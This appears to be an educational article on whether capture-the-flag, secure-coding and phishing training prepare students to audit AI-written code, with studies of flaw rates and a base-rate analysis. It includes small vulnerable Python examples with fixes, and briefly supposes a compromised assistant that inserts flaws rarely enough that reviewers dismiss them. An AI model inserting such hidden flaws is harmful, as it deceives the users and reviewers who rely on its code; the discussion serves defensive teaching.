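# Teaching students to audit AI-written code with capture-the-flag, secure-coding and security-awareness training

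## How programmers are taught security, and what auditing an assistant's code involves

Software security deals with keeping attackers from misusing programs. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in code that an attacker can exploit, and auditing code means reading it for such flaws before anyone uses it. Three kinds of teaching introduce programmers to security. Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises have players exploit planted flaws, secure-coding courses show common flaws and how to fix them, and security-awareness training uses short, repeated instruction to change everyday behaviour. Many programmers take no security course at university. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of computer science students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison graduate without one.

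All of this teaching developed around code that people wrote. Students can now have an AI coding assistant, a tool built on a large language model (LLM), write or edit code for them, and they have to decide whether to trust code they didn't write. Whether the older teaching prepares them for that decision depends partly on what students do in its exercises.

### Capture-the-flag

According to Klosterman's *Brief History of CTFs*, the first CTF took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a US hacker convention. Players try to get a hidden string of characters, the flag, which proves that their attack worked because they can reach it only by exploiting a flaw.

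Most contests follow the jeopardy format, named after the television quiz, in which players solve independent puzzles that are sorted by subject and worth more points the harder they are. In *picoCTF*, Chapman and Brumley (2013) describe a ten-day contest of this kind, with 57 puzzles, that drew between 8,000 and 10,000 school pupils. In one puzzle, "Try Them All!", players received a leaked password hash, the scrambled form in which a well-run website stores a password, and had to write a program that hashed likely passwords until one matched. A total of 1,279 teams solved it, and 571 teams solved another puzzle on a flaw called SQL injection.

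Universities have adopted the format for coursework. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes two such games, with 8 and 15 challenges, set as homework in an introductory security course in Singapore. The website showed immediately whether a flag was right, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. In pwn.college's *Web Security* (2024), a university module, students get a small working web server and are advised to read its code to find the weakness. The accompanying text generally explains the type of flaw first, so students know what to look for but must work out where it is and how to exploit it.

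Attack-defence contests test a broader set of skills. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) reserves the name CTF for this format, in which every team gets an identical copy of a server running several flawed programs. Each team must find the flaws, patch its own copy without breaking the programs, and exploit the same flaws to steal flags from the other teams. In one of the paper's examples, a small social network, users log in with a password and set a status line. The organisers' automatic checker creates a user whose status is the flag, then logs in again to confirm that the network still works. Rival teams learn the username but not the password, so they need a flaw that lets them read the status without logging in. The defenders cannot tell which user belongs to the organisers, so they have to protect every user.

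This format is the closest CTF comes to an audit, because teams read unfamiliar code in order to repair it. It also takes a lot of resources to run. Vigna and colleagues counted only eight interactive contests among the top fifty on CTFtime, the main listing site. Their own iCTF, which started in 2003, switched to separate challenges for its 2023 edition, according to Shellphish's *iCTF* page. Lyu and colleagues also describe defence-only contests, in which students keep a simulated company's network running while volunteers attack it. These contests teach system administration more than code reading.

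A few capture-the-flag contests now allow LLMs. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran one across three regions, described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, and required teams to submit conversation logs or records of what their software did. Teams in that contest use the model to help capture flags, and nobody has to vet its code for later use.

### Secure-coding courses

Secure-coding courses work largely from lists of weaknesses. The best known is the OWASP Top 10, which ranks the most serious kinds in web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit, started it in 2003 and revises it every three or four years. The security consultancy NVISO calls the list an awareness document in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), but teachers also use it as a syllabus. For instance, CodeSignal's *Preventing Command Injection* is the last lesson of an online course called "A03: Injection",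 named for injection's third place in the 2021 edition.

Injection has since fallen to fifth in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Broken access control (programs that let users do things they have no right to do) comes first, and cryptographic failures come fourth. The list draws on test results for more than 2.8 million applications. These were used to calculate the share of applications with at least one instance of each weakness, so 4,000 copies of a mistake in one program count the same as one copy. Eight of the ten categories come from this data. The other two come from a vote among practitioners, because the data mostly cover what automatic tools can detect.

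Each OWASP category groups entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Since that is far too many to teach, MITRE also publishes a yearly shortlist. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection (CWE-89) second and operating-system command injection (CWE-78) ninth. It includes no cryptographic weaknesses, although OWASP ranks that category above injection, probably because MITRE uses published vulnerability records, while OWASP relies mainly on application tests. A course that followed only the Top 25 could therefore leave out weak encryption and weak password storage.

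The exercises tend to begin with a flaw that the course has already pointed out. In *Lab Exercise sql-injection*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), learners are told that a few lines of Java are vulnerable and rewrite them in a safe form, with the option to get a hint or give up. In a lab from the training catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, participants have to search a Python web application for places where user input enters a database query, then fix them without making unnecessary changes, although the catalogue entry still names the flaw.

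### Security-awareness training

Security-awareness training is for everyone in an organisation, including programmers, and aims to build habits more than technical knowledge. American law has required federal agencies to provide it since the Computer Security Act of 1987. The typical exercise is simulated phishing, in which a security office sends staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email, such as a notice that a password is about to expire, with a link to a supposed sign-in page. Anyone who follows the link lands on a page that explains the warning signs, such as an odd sender address or false urgency. The office records who clicked and who reported the message, then sends another weeks or months later.

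Although these email tests don't involve reading code, their timing makes them relevant to auditing. Staff may know that such tests happen, but the email arrives while they are doing other work, when nobody has asked them to be careful.

### Where an audit could happen

A student building a small web application might need a function that looks up a user by name. The student types the request, and a few seconds later the assistant offers some lines of Python. The student skims them, runs the program, searches for "alice", sees Alice's record, accepts the suggestion and moves on to the next request.

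The student could have audited the code on first reading, before running it, when the function was short and its purpose was fresh in mind. After the test run, the student could have tried an attacker's input as well as a cooperative user's. At acceptance, a teammate, a teacher or an automatic tool could have examined the change before it went into use. The student could also have asked for safe code in the original request, but would still have needed to check what came back.

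Some of these chances shrink with an agent, an assistant that also runs commands and changes files itself. An agent may write the function, test it and report success before the student has read a line, and its change may span a dozen files. Asking the assistant whether its code is secure is always possible and takes little effort, but the answer comes from the same source as the code. That makes it a poor check if the assistant is compromised, meaning that an attacker has influenced its output.

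### Four flaws in code that works

Four flaws recur in studies of how people review code. Each fits in a few lines, and each sits in a function that does what the student asked for. The first is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the student's function might look like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
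    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A search for `alice` returns Alice's record, so the test passes. But the function pastes whatever the user typed into the query, where the database reads it as part of the command. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into one that is true for every row and receives the whole table. Programmers have known about this since at least 1998, the date of the earliest work that OpenSSF's *CWE-89* guide cites. The repair is a placeholder, which keeps the text apart from the command:

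```python
db.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

A normal test, such as a search for `O'Brien`, would have crashed the first version because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. A student might well take the crash for an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw.

Command injection follows the same logic with the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on a computer. In Python it often enters through the setting `shell=True`:

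```python
def line_count(filename):
    return subprocess.check_output(f"wc -l {filename}", shell=True, text=True)
```

The function returns the correct number of lines for `report.txt`. If the input is `report.txt; echo Hello`, it counts the lines and then runs `echo Hello`, because a semicolon separates commands in the shell. An attacker could replace `echo Hello` with any command. Passing the command to Python as a list, `["wc", "-l", filename]`, and leaving out `shell=True` prevents this, because Python then runs `wc` without a shell to interpret the semicolon.

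With encryption the trouble is harder to see, since no strange input is necessary. AES is a standard and sound method of encryption that works on blocks of 16 bytes. A programmer must also choose a mode, the rule for handling successive blocks, and the simplest is ECB:

```python
def encrypt(key, text):
    return AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB).encrypt(pad(text, 16))

def decrypt(key, data):
    return unpad(AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB).decrypt(data), 16)
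```

This code uses ECB, which encrypts equal blocks to equal output under the same key. If a company encrypts each salary in a table this way under one key, a thief without the key can still see which employees earn the same. The obvious test, which is to encrypt a message, decrypt it and compare, doesn't catch this flaw, and the output looks like gibberish, as it should. Safer modes such as GCM mix a fresh value into each message. They take slightly more code because the program has to store that value and a check code with the message.

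The last flaw concerns stored passwords. A website should keep only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse:

```python
def hash_password(password):
    return hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

def check_password(password, stored):
    return hash_password(password) == stored
```

A login that uses MD5 hashes accepts only the right password, but MD5 is so fast that a thief with a stolen table of hashes can test billions of guesses a second on a graphics card. This is the same attack as in the picoCTF puzzle, only much faster. Two users with the same password also get the same hash. Functions designed for passwords, such as Argon2 or bcrypt, are deliberately slow and add a random value, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords produce different hashes.

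A functional test checks that the right input gives the right output, and all four pieces of code meet that standard. Static analysis, which automatically checks code for known weak patterns without running it, can do better because each flaw is visible in the text. Datadog's rule *variable sql statement injection*, for example, looks for SQL queries in Python that a program assembles from variable text, and classes them as errors under CWE-89. But such rules match patterns and take little account of what the code is for. Using MD5 to spot duplicate holiday photos is harmless, so a warning about it would be a false alarm. Rules can also miss flaws. A page that fails to check whether a user may see a record contains no suspicious word to match. MITRE ranks that omission, missing authorization, fourth on its Top 25.

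### Knowing, finding and looking

Students can miss the flaw in `find_user` for different reasons. Some do not know that SQL injection exists. Others could explain it in an exam but would miss it halfway down a 300-line file, where they must also trace whether `name` comes from a web form filled in by a stranger or from the program itself. Still others would find it within a minute if asked to look, but nobody asks, and they move on because the search for "alice" works.

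These failures involve three separate skills: knowing a type of flaw, finding it when told to look, and looking without being told. Researchers need a different test for each. A quiz can test whether people know a flaw. To test whether they can find it, researchers give them code and ask what is wrong with it. Testing whether people look without being told is harder, because researchers have to set an ordinary programming task without mentioning security and watch what people check. A security cue is anything that tells a person to look for flaws, such as an instruction, a warning or the setting of a security exercise. Once a cue is present, the study no longer measures whether people would have looked on their own.

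CTF and secure-coding exercises teach students to recognise and find flaws, but not to check for them unprompted, since everyone who opens an exercise expects a flaw. Simulated phishing does train that habit, though with emails instead of code. The habit is also of limited use without knowledge of specific flaws. A wary student who has never heard of SQL injection could read all three lines of `find_user` carefully and see nothing wrong.

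## Theory: how an exercise differs from a real audit

Transfer means using a skill in a situation different from the one in which a person learned it. For example, a student who repaired an SQL injection flaw in a lab last term transfers that skill by noticing one in an AI assistant's answer. The University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* defines near transfer as transfer between very similar situations, and far transfer as transfer between situations that seem remote from each other.

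Psychologists have argued since at least 1901 about how often people manage far transfer. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed the lack of agreement on researchers comparing unlike cases. Because two situations can be alike in some ways and different in others, they proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much the person must remember without help. The other six describe how the situations differ in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but researchers had yet to test the critical conditions for many key questions. They thought it misguided to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer.

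By these dimensions, subject matter and medium change little when a student goes from a secure-coding lab to an assistant's code, since both tasks consist of reading code on a screen, possibly in the same language. Months may have passed, and the student's purpose has changed from earning marks for a repair to finishing a program. The largest change is probably in what the student must remember without a reminder, because OpenSSF's lab points out the vulnerable lines and an assistant's answer doesn't.

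Teachers of other subjects face the same problem. According to *Transfer*, a review for the life sciences, students have often learned the material but don't realise that it applies in a new context.

### Five differences between a CTF task and an audit

A CTF player knows that the program contains a flaw, so a player who has read all of it and found nothing must have missed something, and reads it again. An auditor who finds nothing may have missed a flaw or may have read sound code, and has to decide when to stop.

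Every CTF puzzle contains at least one flaw, while many files in an ordinary project contain none. Research on visual search suggests that this difference matters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which radiologists and airport security officers showed it, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare.

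People may miss rare targets partly because they come to want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, call this a shift in criterion. When targets hardly ever appear, "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and people start to give it too readily. A reviewer could well do the same after fifty clean functions. The effect could be larger or smaller in code, because people in these experiments search pictures for a kind of object the experimenter has described, whereas a reviewer reads text for minutes, may be looking for dozens of kinds of flaw, and can run a scanner as a second check.

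Psychologists' search experiments, like CTF exercises, long made targets far more common than they are in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the usual laboratory search, where 50% or 100% of trials contain a target, with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

A CTF website also confirms success at once. A reviewer who misses the flaw in `find_user` learns of it only if an attacker uses it or a later reader finds it. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets. Pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly didn't help. Detection improved only when the experimenters mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and this also raised false alarms. A CTF session closely resembles such a burst, so students who did a short exercise just before an audit might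 find more flaws and also report more that aren't there. The experiment offers much less support for a course taken a year earlier, because its bursts came in the middle of the search they were meant to improve.

In a CTF task, a player needs only one attack that works. Capturing the flag confirms that the weakness is real, and the player can ignore the rest of the program. An auditor has to judge the whole program, including the parts that turn out to be sound, and no single attack can show that code is safe. Auditors also have to decide whether a weakness matters in context, as with MD5 and the holiday photos. Even teams that patch code in attack-defence contests know from the start that something needs patching.

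A CTF player can concentrate on finding flaws, while the student with the web application is also trying to get a search page running. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Rewards also affect how people search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards, although rarity still affected their search more than reward did. CTF players earn points for finding flaws, whereas a student using an AI assistant usually gets credit for a program that runs.

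Distrust alone doesn't seem to make people check code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it. Simulated phishing comes closest to the conditions of an audit among the common kinds of security training, because what people need to spot is also rare.

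### How often AI-written code contains a flaw

The measured rate of flaws in AI-written code depends heavily on how researchers obtained the code. Some give a model tasks where a particular flaw is easy to introduce and count how often the model introduces it. Others scan published AI-written code for flaws.

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, regularly runs a test meant to provoke insecure code from AI models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, spread evenly over four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that explains what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks the result.

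Models failed 45% of the tasks in spring. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from the summer, put the failure rate at roughly 44%. In late October, Veracode (2026) reported that models failed 38% of tasks on average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, each passing 73%.

The October average combines very different pass rates for different types of flaw. Models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 84% of the SQL injection tasks. They passed only 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which a program puts a stranger's text into a web page and the visitor's browser runs it as code. They passed 13% of the tasks on log injection, in which a stranger's text reaches a log file unfiltered and can forge entries there.

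Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that these four rates average about 50%, well short of the 62% in the headline. Vonk also pointed out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the gain may come from newer models joining the list. In spring, the four types also averaged less than the headline, 49% against 55%, although the two numbers should match because each type had 20 of the 80 tasks. A safer estimate is that models fail between 38% and 50% of these tasks.

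Similar tests give results that are as bad or worse. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study paid for by Checkmarx, another security vendor. Four recent models attempted 200 tasks, each designed around a flaw. They produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. At least 47% of each model's answers were therefore insecure but would pass a functional test. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks built around nine catalogued weaknesses. Two scanners found nothing wrong in 54% of first drafts from Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and in 31% of those from Haiku 4.5.

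All three tests measure how often a model makes a mistake on tasks where that mistake is possible. An auditor of a whole project also reads plenty of ordinary code where it isn't possible, such as a function that sorts dates and has no query to inject into.

Surveys of published code come closer to what an auditor would see. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and scanned the files with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue. The survey covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Weaknesses appeared in 16% to 19% of Python files, depending on the assistant, about 9% of JavaScript files, and 2.5% to 7% of TypeScript files.

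That 12% is a rough guide at best. Schreiber and Tippe collected the files in February 2024, and more than nine in ten came from ChatGPT, so the survey describes assistants that are nearly three years old. CodeQL can't detect logical flaws, so the true rate could be higher. But Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below a comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written, and the first weakness typically appeared 43 lines below that comment, so some of the flaws may be the programmer's own. The sample may be quite relevant to students, because Schreiber and Tippe suspect that people who leave such comments are often learners or inexperienced developers.

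Another survey, by Fu and colleagues, found more weaknesses, detecting them in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets that GitHub Copilot had written in public projects (cited in Andročec, 2026, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*). In Andročec's experiment, two coding agents built 400 complete web applications from ordinary specifications. Scanners reported 6,721 findings, about 17 per application, after Andročec set aside 832 likely false alarms. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them, and more than a fifth concerned vulnerable or outdated libraries, which a student would not find by reading the agent's code. Half the applications came from prompts with an extra paragraph of security requirements, and those had about a third fewer findings.

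The base rate, the share of code under review that contains a flaw, therefore depends on the unit of code as well as the method. If 12% of files had a flaw and flaws fell at random, a project of ten files would contain at least one 72% of the time. Real flaws cluster (Schreiber and Tippe counted 4,241 weaknesses in their 861 flawed files), which would lower that figure. Still, an auditor of a whole application can reasonably assume, as a CTF player does, that it contains a flaw, though the same assumption about a single function is usually false.

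### What the base rate does to a reviewer's warnings

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 files, catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Both accuracy figures are invented and stay the same in every row of this table.

| Share of files with a flaw | Flawed files caught | Sound files wrongly flagged | Flagged files that are really flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 400 of 450 (89%) |
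| 12% | 96 of 120 | 88 of 880 | 96 of 184 (52%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 of 1, on average | 99.9 of 999, on average | 0.8 of 100.7 (under 1%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a warning is almost certainly right in the top row and almost certainly wrong in the bottom one, because false alarms come from sound files, which become more numerous as flaws become rarer. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

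The middle row uses Schreiber and Tippe's rate, which gives the reviewer 184 suspicious files to look into, 88 of them fine. Skill at exploiting flaws could help here, because an auditor who can write a working attack can sort real flaws from imagined ones. The audit is worth doing despite the wasted effort, because only 24 of the 816 files that the reviewer passes contain a flaw, or about 3%, compared with 12% of files before the review.

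The rate in the bottom row could describe a compromised assistant that inserts a flaw only occasionally, though it does not come from any survey. The attacker would choose how often to insert flaws, and could keep them rare enough that a reviewer's suspicions are nearly always false alarms.

If every sample in an exercise has a flaw, every warning is right, however careless the student. A student who marks all 1,000 files as insecure without opening them gets a perfect score, but the same method would raise 880 false alarms on the files in the middle row. Such an exercise can measure how many flaws students catch, but it can't measure whether they can tell flawed code from sound code, or give them practice at it. Teachers could add sound samples and take marks off for false alarms. Even with equal numbers of flawed and sound files, though, an exercise would overstate how reliable students'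 warnings are, since 89% of the example reviewer's warnings would be right, compared with 52% when only 12% of files are flawed.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's accuracy stays fixed, but research on rare targets suggests that it would change. Suppose that when 12% of files are flawed, the reviewer grows less suspicious, catching only 60% of flawed files and wrongly flagging only 5% of sound ones. Warnings would then be right 62% of the time, which looks like an improvement, but 48 flawed files would get through instead of 24. A teacher who looked only at the share of a student's warnings that were correct would not see that the student was missing twice as many flawed files.

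### Why knowledge of flaws might carry over anyway

The differences so far concern the situation in which students look for flaws. The flaws themselves may be much the same. If so, students who have learned to recognise SQL injection in a course don't need to learn anything new to recognise it in AI-written code.

There are good reasons to expect that. Models learn to program from public code, and Veracode attributes the failures in its spring tests to the old code and insecure habits common in it. If that is right, an assistant's mistakes should look like the ones in textbooks. Schreiber and Tippe found 77 types of weakness, and the five most severe were SQL injection, command injection, code injection and two kinds of hard-coded password or credential. Four of the five were on MITRE's Top 25 for 2024. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, this is near transfer in both the skill and the subject matter.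 Flaws also cluster, so a student who finds one in a file has a reason to search the rest of it.

But some of this agreement with the textbook comes from how researchers look for weaknesses. Veracode and Surikov wrote or chose their tasks to match catalogued weaknesses, so they could hardly have found any others. CodeQL has rules for 123 types of weakness in Python and reports only what those rules describe. A weakness such as missing authorization, which has no telltale pattern, would seldom appear in these results.

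Assistants have also become better at avoiding the flaws that are easiest to recognise. An f-string in a SQL query is visible on a single line, and models now avoid SQL injection in about five of every six of Veracode's tasks. Log injection can be harder to spot, because a reader may have to follow user input through several functions, and perhaps a database, before it reaches the log. Vonk worries that reviewers who no longer see the familiar mistakes will check the rest less carefully. Cross-site scripting falls between SQL injection and log injection. Models still fail most of the cross-site scripting tasks, but Vonk notes that the repair nearly always follows the same pattern, such as using `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` in JavaScript, and a course can teach students to search for that.

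If pattern knowledge carries over, trained students should beat untrained ones when asked to audit an AI assistant's code. Their advantage should be large for SQL injection and weak password hashing, and smaller for flaws they can find only by tracing data through a program. The knowledge would not help students who accept the code without reading it.

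## Evaluations of capture-the-flag, secure-coding courses and awareness training

Researchers have evaluated security training by measuring whether people enjoyed it, how skilled they felt afterwards, how they scored on a test, and how they later behaved. Only later behaviour can show whether people look for danger without being told to. Evaluations of CTF and secure-coding courses have mostly gone no further than test scores, whereas the largest trials of phishing training recorded what staff did with emails during their normal work. None of these studies had people audit AI-written code.

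### What students learn from CTF

The number of flags students capture is a loose guide to how well they know the subject. In the Singapore course where Vykopal and colleagues set two CTF games as homework, 37 of the 120 students agreed to take part in the study, and only two of them had played a CTF before. Their total game scores, including optional bonus puzzles, correlated at 0.50 with their marks in the rest of the course (0 would mean no relation and 1 an identical ranking). Without the bonus puzzles, the correlation was only 0.31. Students had more than three weeks for each game and most hints were free, so the typical student got full marks, which made it hard to tell strong students from weak ones. The course had no comparison group, so the correlation may only mean that strong students did well in both the games and the rest of the course.

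Thirteen of the 16 students who answered a survey after the games said they would choose CTF over ordinary homework in future. The other 21 participants didn't answer, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may not have liked the games.

The game records also suggest that some students submitted flags they hadn't captured, so a correct flag doesn't prove that the student who submitted it exploited the flaw. Six students solved puzzles without downloading a file they needed to analyse. In one pair of linked puzzles, seven students submitted the second flag between 9 and 53 seconds after the first, although the researchers estimated that an expert would need at least 75 seconds. When the instructors questioned students about suspicious submissions, three admitted to using other people's flags.

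Research on CTF in schools reports larger benefits, but mostly on weaker measures such as enjoyment, self-rating and success at the puzzles themselves. *Beyond the Flag* (Le, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 papers selected from an academic database. Pupils in the picoCTF contest voluntarily spent an average of 11 to 12 hours on the puzzles, and some completed attacks that universities normally teach. In one workshop, 92 of 96 pupils reported moderate or great enjoyment. In one series of summer camps, over 90% of participants said they understood cybersecurity better afterwards. The review also notes that some pupils find competition stressful, and that contests that deduct points for hints discourage pupils from asking for help.

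Le and colleagues conclude that CTF skills carry over to professional work, but they cite a single study for this. They also report that pupils in that study solved more than 70% of the CTF tasks, but this measures performance inside the exercise, and showing that skills carry over requires a test outside it. They repeat a claim that people retain about 20% of what they hear or read and up to 90% of what they do, which has circulated in education for decades without experimental evidence.

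Two university studies compared students' scores outside the exercise. Cole (2022), in *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises*, assigned both kinds of exercise in an introductory security class. The traditional exercises led students through a fixed series of steps, while the CTF-style ones left them to find their own route to a flag. Students reported significantly more motivation after the CTF-style exercises, but their scores on the related exam questions did not differ significantly. Cole takes this as evidence that the CTF-style exercises raised motivation without reducing learning, though there was no measurable gain in learning either. Because both kinds of exercise were hands-on, the comparison can't show what either adds to a lecture.

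The other study compared CTF players with students who had done no such exercise. In *Using a CTF Activity to Teach Cloud and Web Security*, Coffman, Romano and colleagues (2022) studied a database course of 38 students at the US Air Force Academy. The course already covered SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but the previous year's teams had often failed to protect their own web projects against them. Coffman and colleagues therefore offered extra credit for either a short CTF, in which students attacked a mock election website and changed the result, or a written description of three of the OWASP Top 10 risks. Sixteen students chose the CTF, seven chose the writing task, and the rest did neither.

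The players enjoyed the CTF, and about 90% strongly agreed that they would recommend it. Among the eight who completed surveys before and after, confidence in carrying out SQL injection and cross-site scripting attacks rose significantly, even though the CTF contained no cross-site scripting. Coffman and colleagues suspected that success at one attack had made students feel capable of others.

Scores in the rest of the course told a different story:

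| Average score | Did the CTF | Did neither activity |
|---|---|---|
| Test: choosing a defence against a flaw | 94% | 77% |
| Test: recognising input that exploits SQL injection | 81% | 87% |
| Test: naming the type of flaw in pseudocode | 50% | 53% |
| Security mark for the team project | 65% (whole team did the CTF) | 75% (nobody on the team did) |

The CTF players did better only on choosing a defence, and two or three students could account for that gap. The pseudocode question comes closest to an audit, since students had to read code and say what was wrong with it. CTF players did no better on it than students who had skipped the activity. One reason may be that the CTF gave step-by-step instructions for each attack, so students got little practice in finding flaws themselves.

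The project mark is the study's closest measure of later behaviour, because students had to secure an application they were building, but it is also the least reliable. Most teams failed to block at least one type of attack, usually cross-site scripting, and so got half marks. Teams that left features out could score higher on security, because a page that takes no input is hard to attack. Students also chose whether to do the CTF, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study can't show that the CTF did harm, but it found no evidence that two hours of attacking a website made students build safer ones.

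One player told Coffman and colleagues that the exercise hadn't really taught them to prevent attacks, but they now knew what some attacks looked like. The researchers responded by proposing a repair stage, in which students would rewrite the vulnerable page and receive a second flag once the page passed a security scan.

### Secure coding inside programming courses

Security Injections@Towson, a project at Towson University in Maryland, provides security lab exercises that any lecturer can add to a first-year programming course. Its team argues that specialist security courses reach too few students, and reach them too late, after they have learned to program without thinking about attackers. Each exercise takes about 25 minutes, according to the project's entry in ATE Central's directory of teaching materials, *Security Injections@Towson*.

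Each exercise covers one kind of mistake, such as failing to check input, letting a number grow too large for its storage space, or writing past the end of a block of memory (a buffer overflow). Students use the accompanying security checklists to mark the places in a program where that mistake could occur. This is close to the reading that an audit requires, though the checklist gives students a strong security cue, including which mistake to look for.

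Kaza, Hawthorne and colleagues, who include members of the Towson team, told the US standards agency NIST that the project had produced more than 50 modules and that over 360 teachers at 221 institutions had completed modules themselves. They also cited assessments of more than 1,600 students from a range of institutions. They said the exercises help students retain, understand and apply secure-coding ideas in introductory courses, and raise awareness of security in all computing courses.

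That group is far larger than in any of the CTF studies, and it consists of ordinary programming students instead of contest volunteers. But the claim comes from the people who built the material, and Kaza and colleagues give no scores, so the size of the gain is unclear. *Injecting Security in the Curriculum*, an earlier paper on the project, mentions controlled experiments, which would be stronger evidence than a rise in scores over a term that also included other teaching. All of these outcomes concern what students know and can do in the course that taught them, but students might audit an assistant's code a year later, in a course that never mentions security.

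The choice of topics also limits how much of the material an auditor could use. Unchecked input lies behind SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and log injection, so a student who has learned to ask where a value comes from can apply that question to much AI-written code. Integer and buffer overflows mainly affect languages such as C and C++, and a student whose assistant writes Python or JavaScript will seldom meet them. Researchers have since used Towson material to teach the control group in a classroom trial with insecure AI code, which gives more direct evidence of how the material affects auditing.

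### Phishing training at work

The best evidence on how training changes behaviour comes from simulated phishing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who fell for an email saw one of several kinds of training page, except those in the control group, who got no training.

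Employees in the training groups fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered much more. About 2% of recipients fell for a message asking them to update an Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one announcing a change to the vacation policy. The hospital system also required staff to take an annual awareness course, but how recently they had taken it made no significant difference.

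Inattention probably explains part of this. Three-quarters of the people who reached a training page stayed for a minute or less, and a third closed it immediately. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but people who choose to finish training may already be more careful with email. The randomised comparison doesn't have this problem, because people were assigned to groups at random.

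Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found no protective effect from training pages shown after they clicked a link in a phishing email. The training could even make employees more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because it gave them a false sense of security. Warnings on suspicious emails worked better and reduced the number of people who fell for them. A button for reporting suspicious messages also helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, because some people in such a large workforce reported each one early.

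The trials produced findings that a survey at the end of a course could not have. They counted clicks from everyone who received an email, including people who closed the training page at once and would have skipped a survey too. The emails arrived during ordinary work, so the trials measured whether staff noticed danger without a cue. The trials also ran for months, long enough for the effect of a single lesson to fade. A survey would have covered only people who chose to answer, and it would have asked them to judge their own skill. Such judgements can mislead, as the Air Force students' confidence about an attack they had never practised shows.

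Spotting a phishing email is very different from auditing code. Judging an email takes seconds, and the warning signs are usually easy to see, whereas a reader may need several minutes to find that a function passes user input into a query. The training in these trials was also brief, and a ten-week secure-coding course might well do more. Even so, the trials give reason to doubt that a short reminder will make students check an assistant's code. Lain and colleagues' result on warnings suggests that a cue at the moment of decision may be more useful than an earlier lesson. For a student, the cue might be a note beside the suggested code, such as "This builds a database query from user input."

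The gap between the Outlook and vacation emails probably has a parallel in code. If the difficulty of spotting a flaw matters more than training, trained students may catch obvious flaws but do little better than anyone else on well-hidden ones.

### AI as a CTF player

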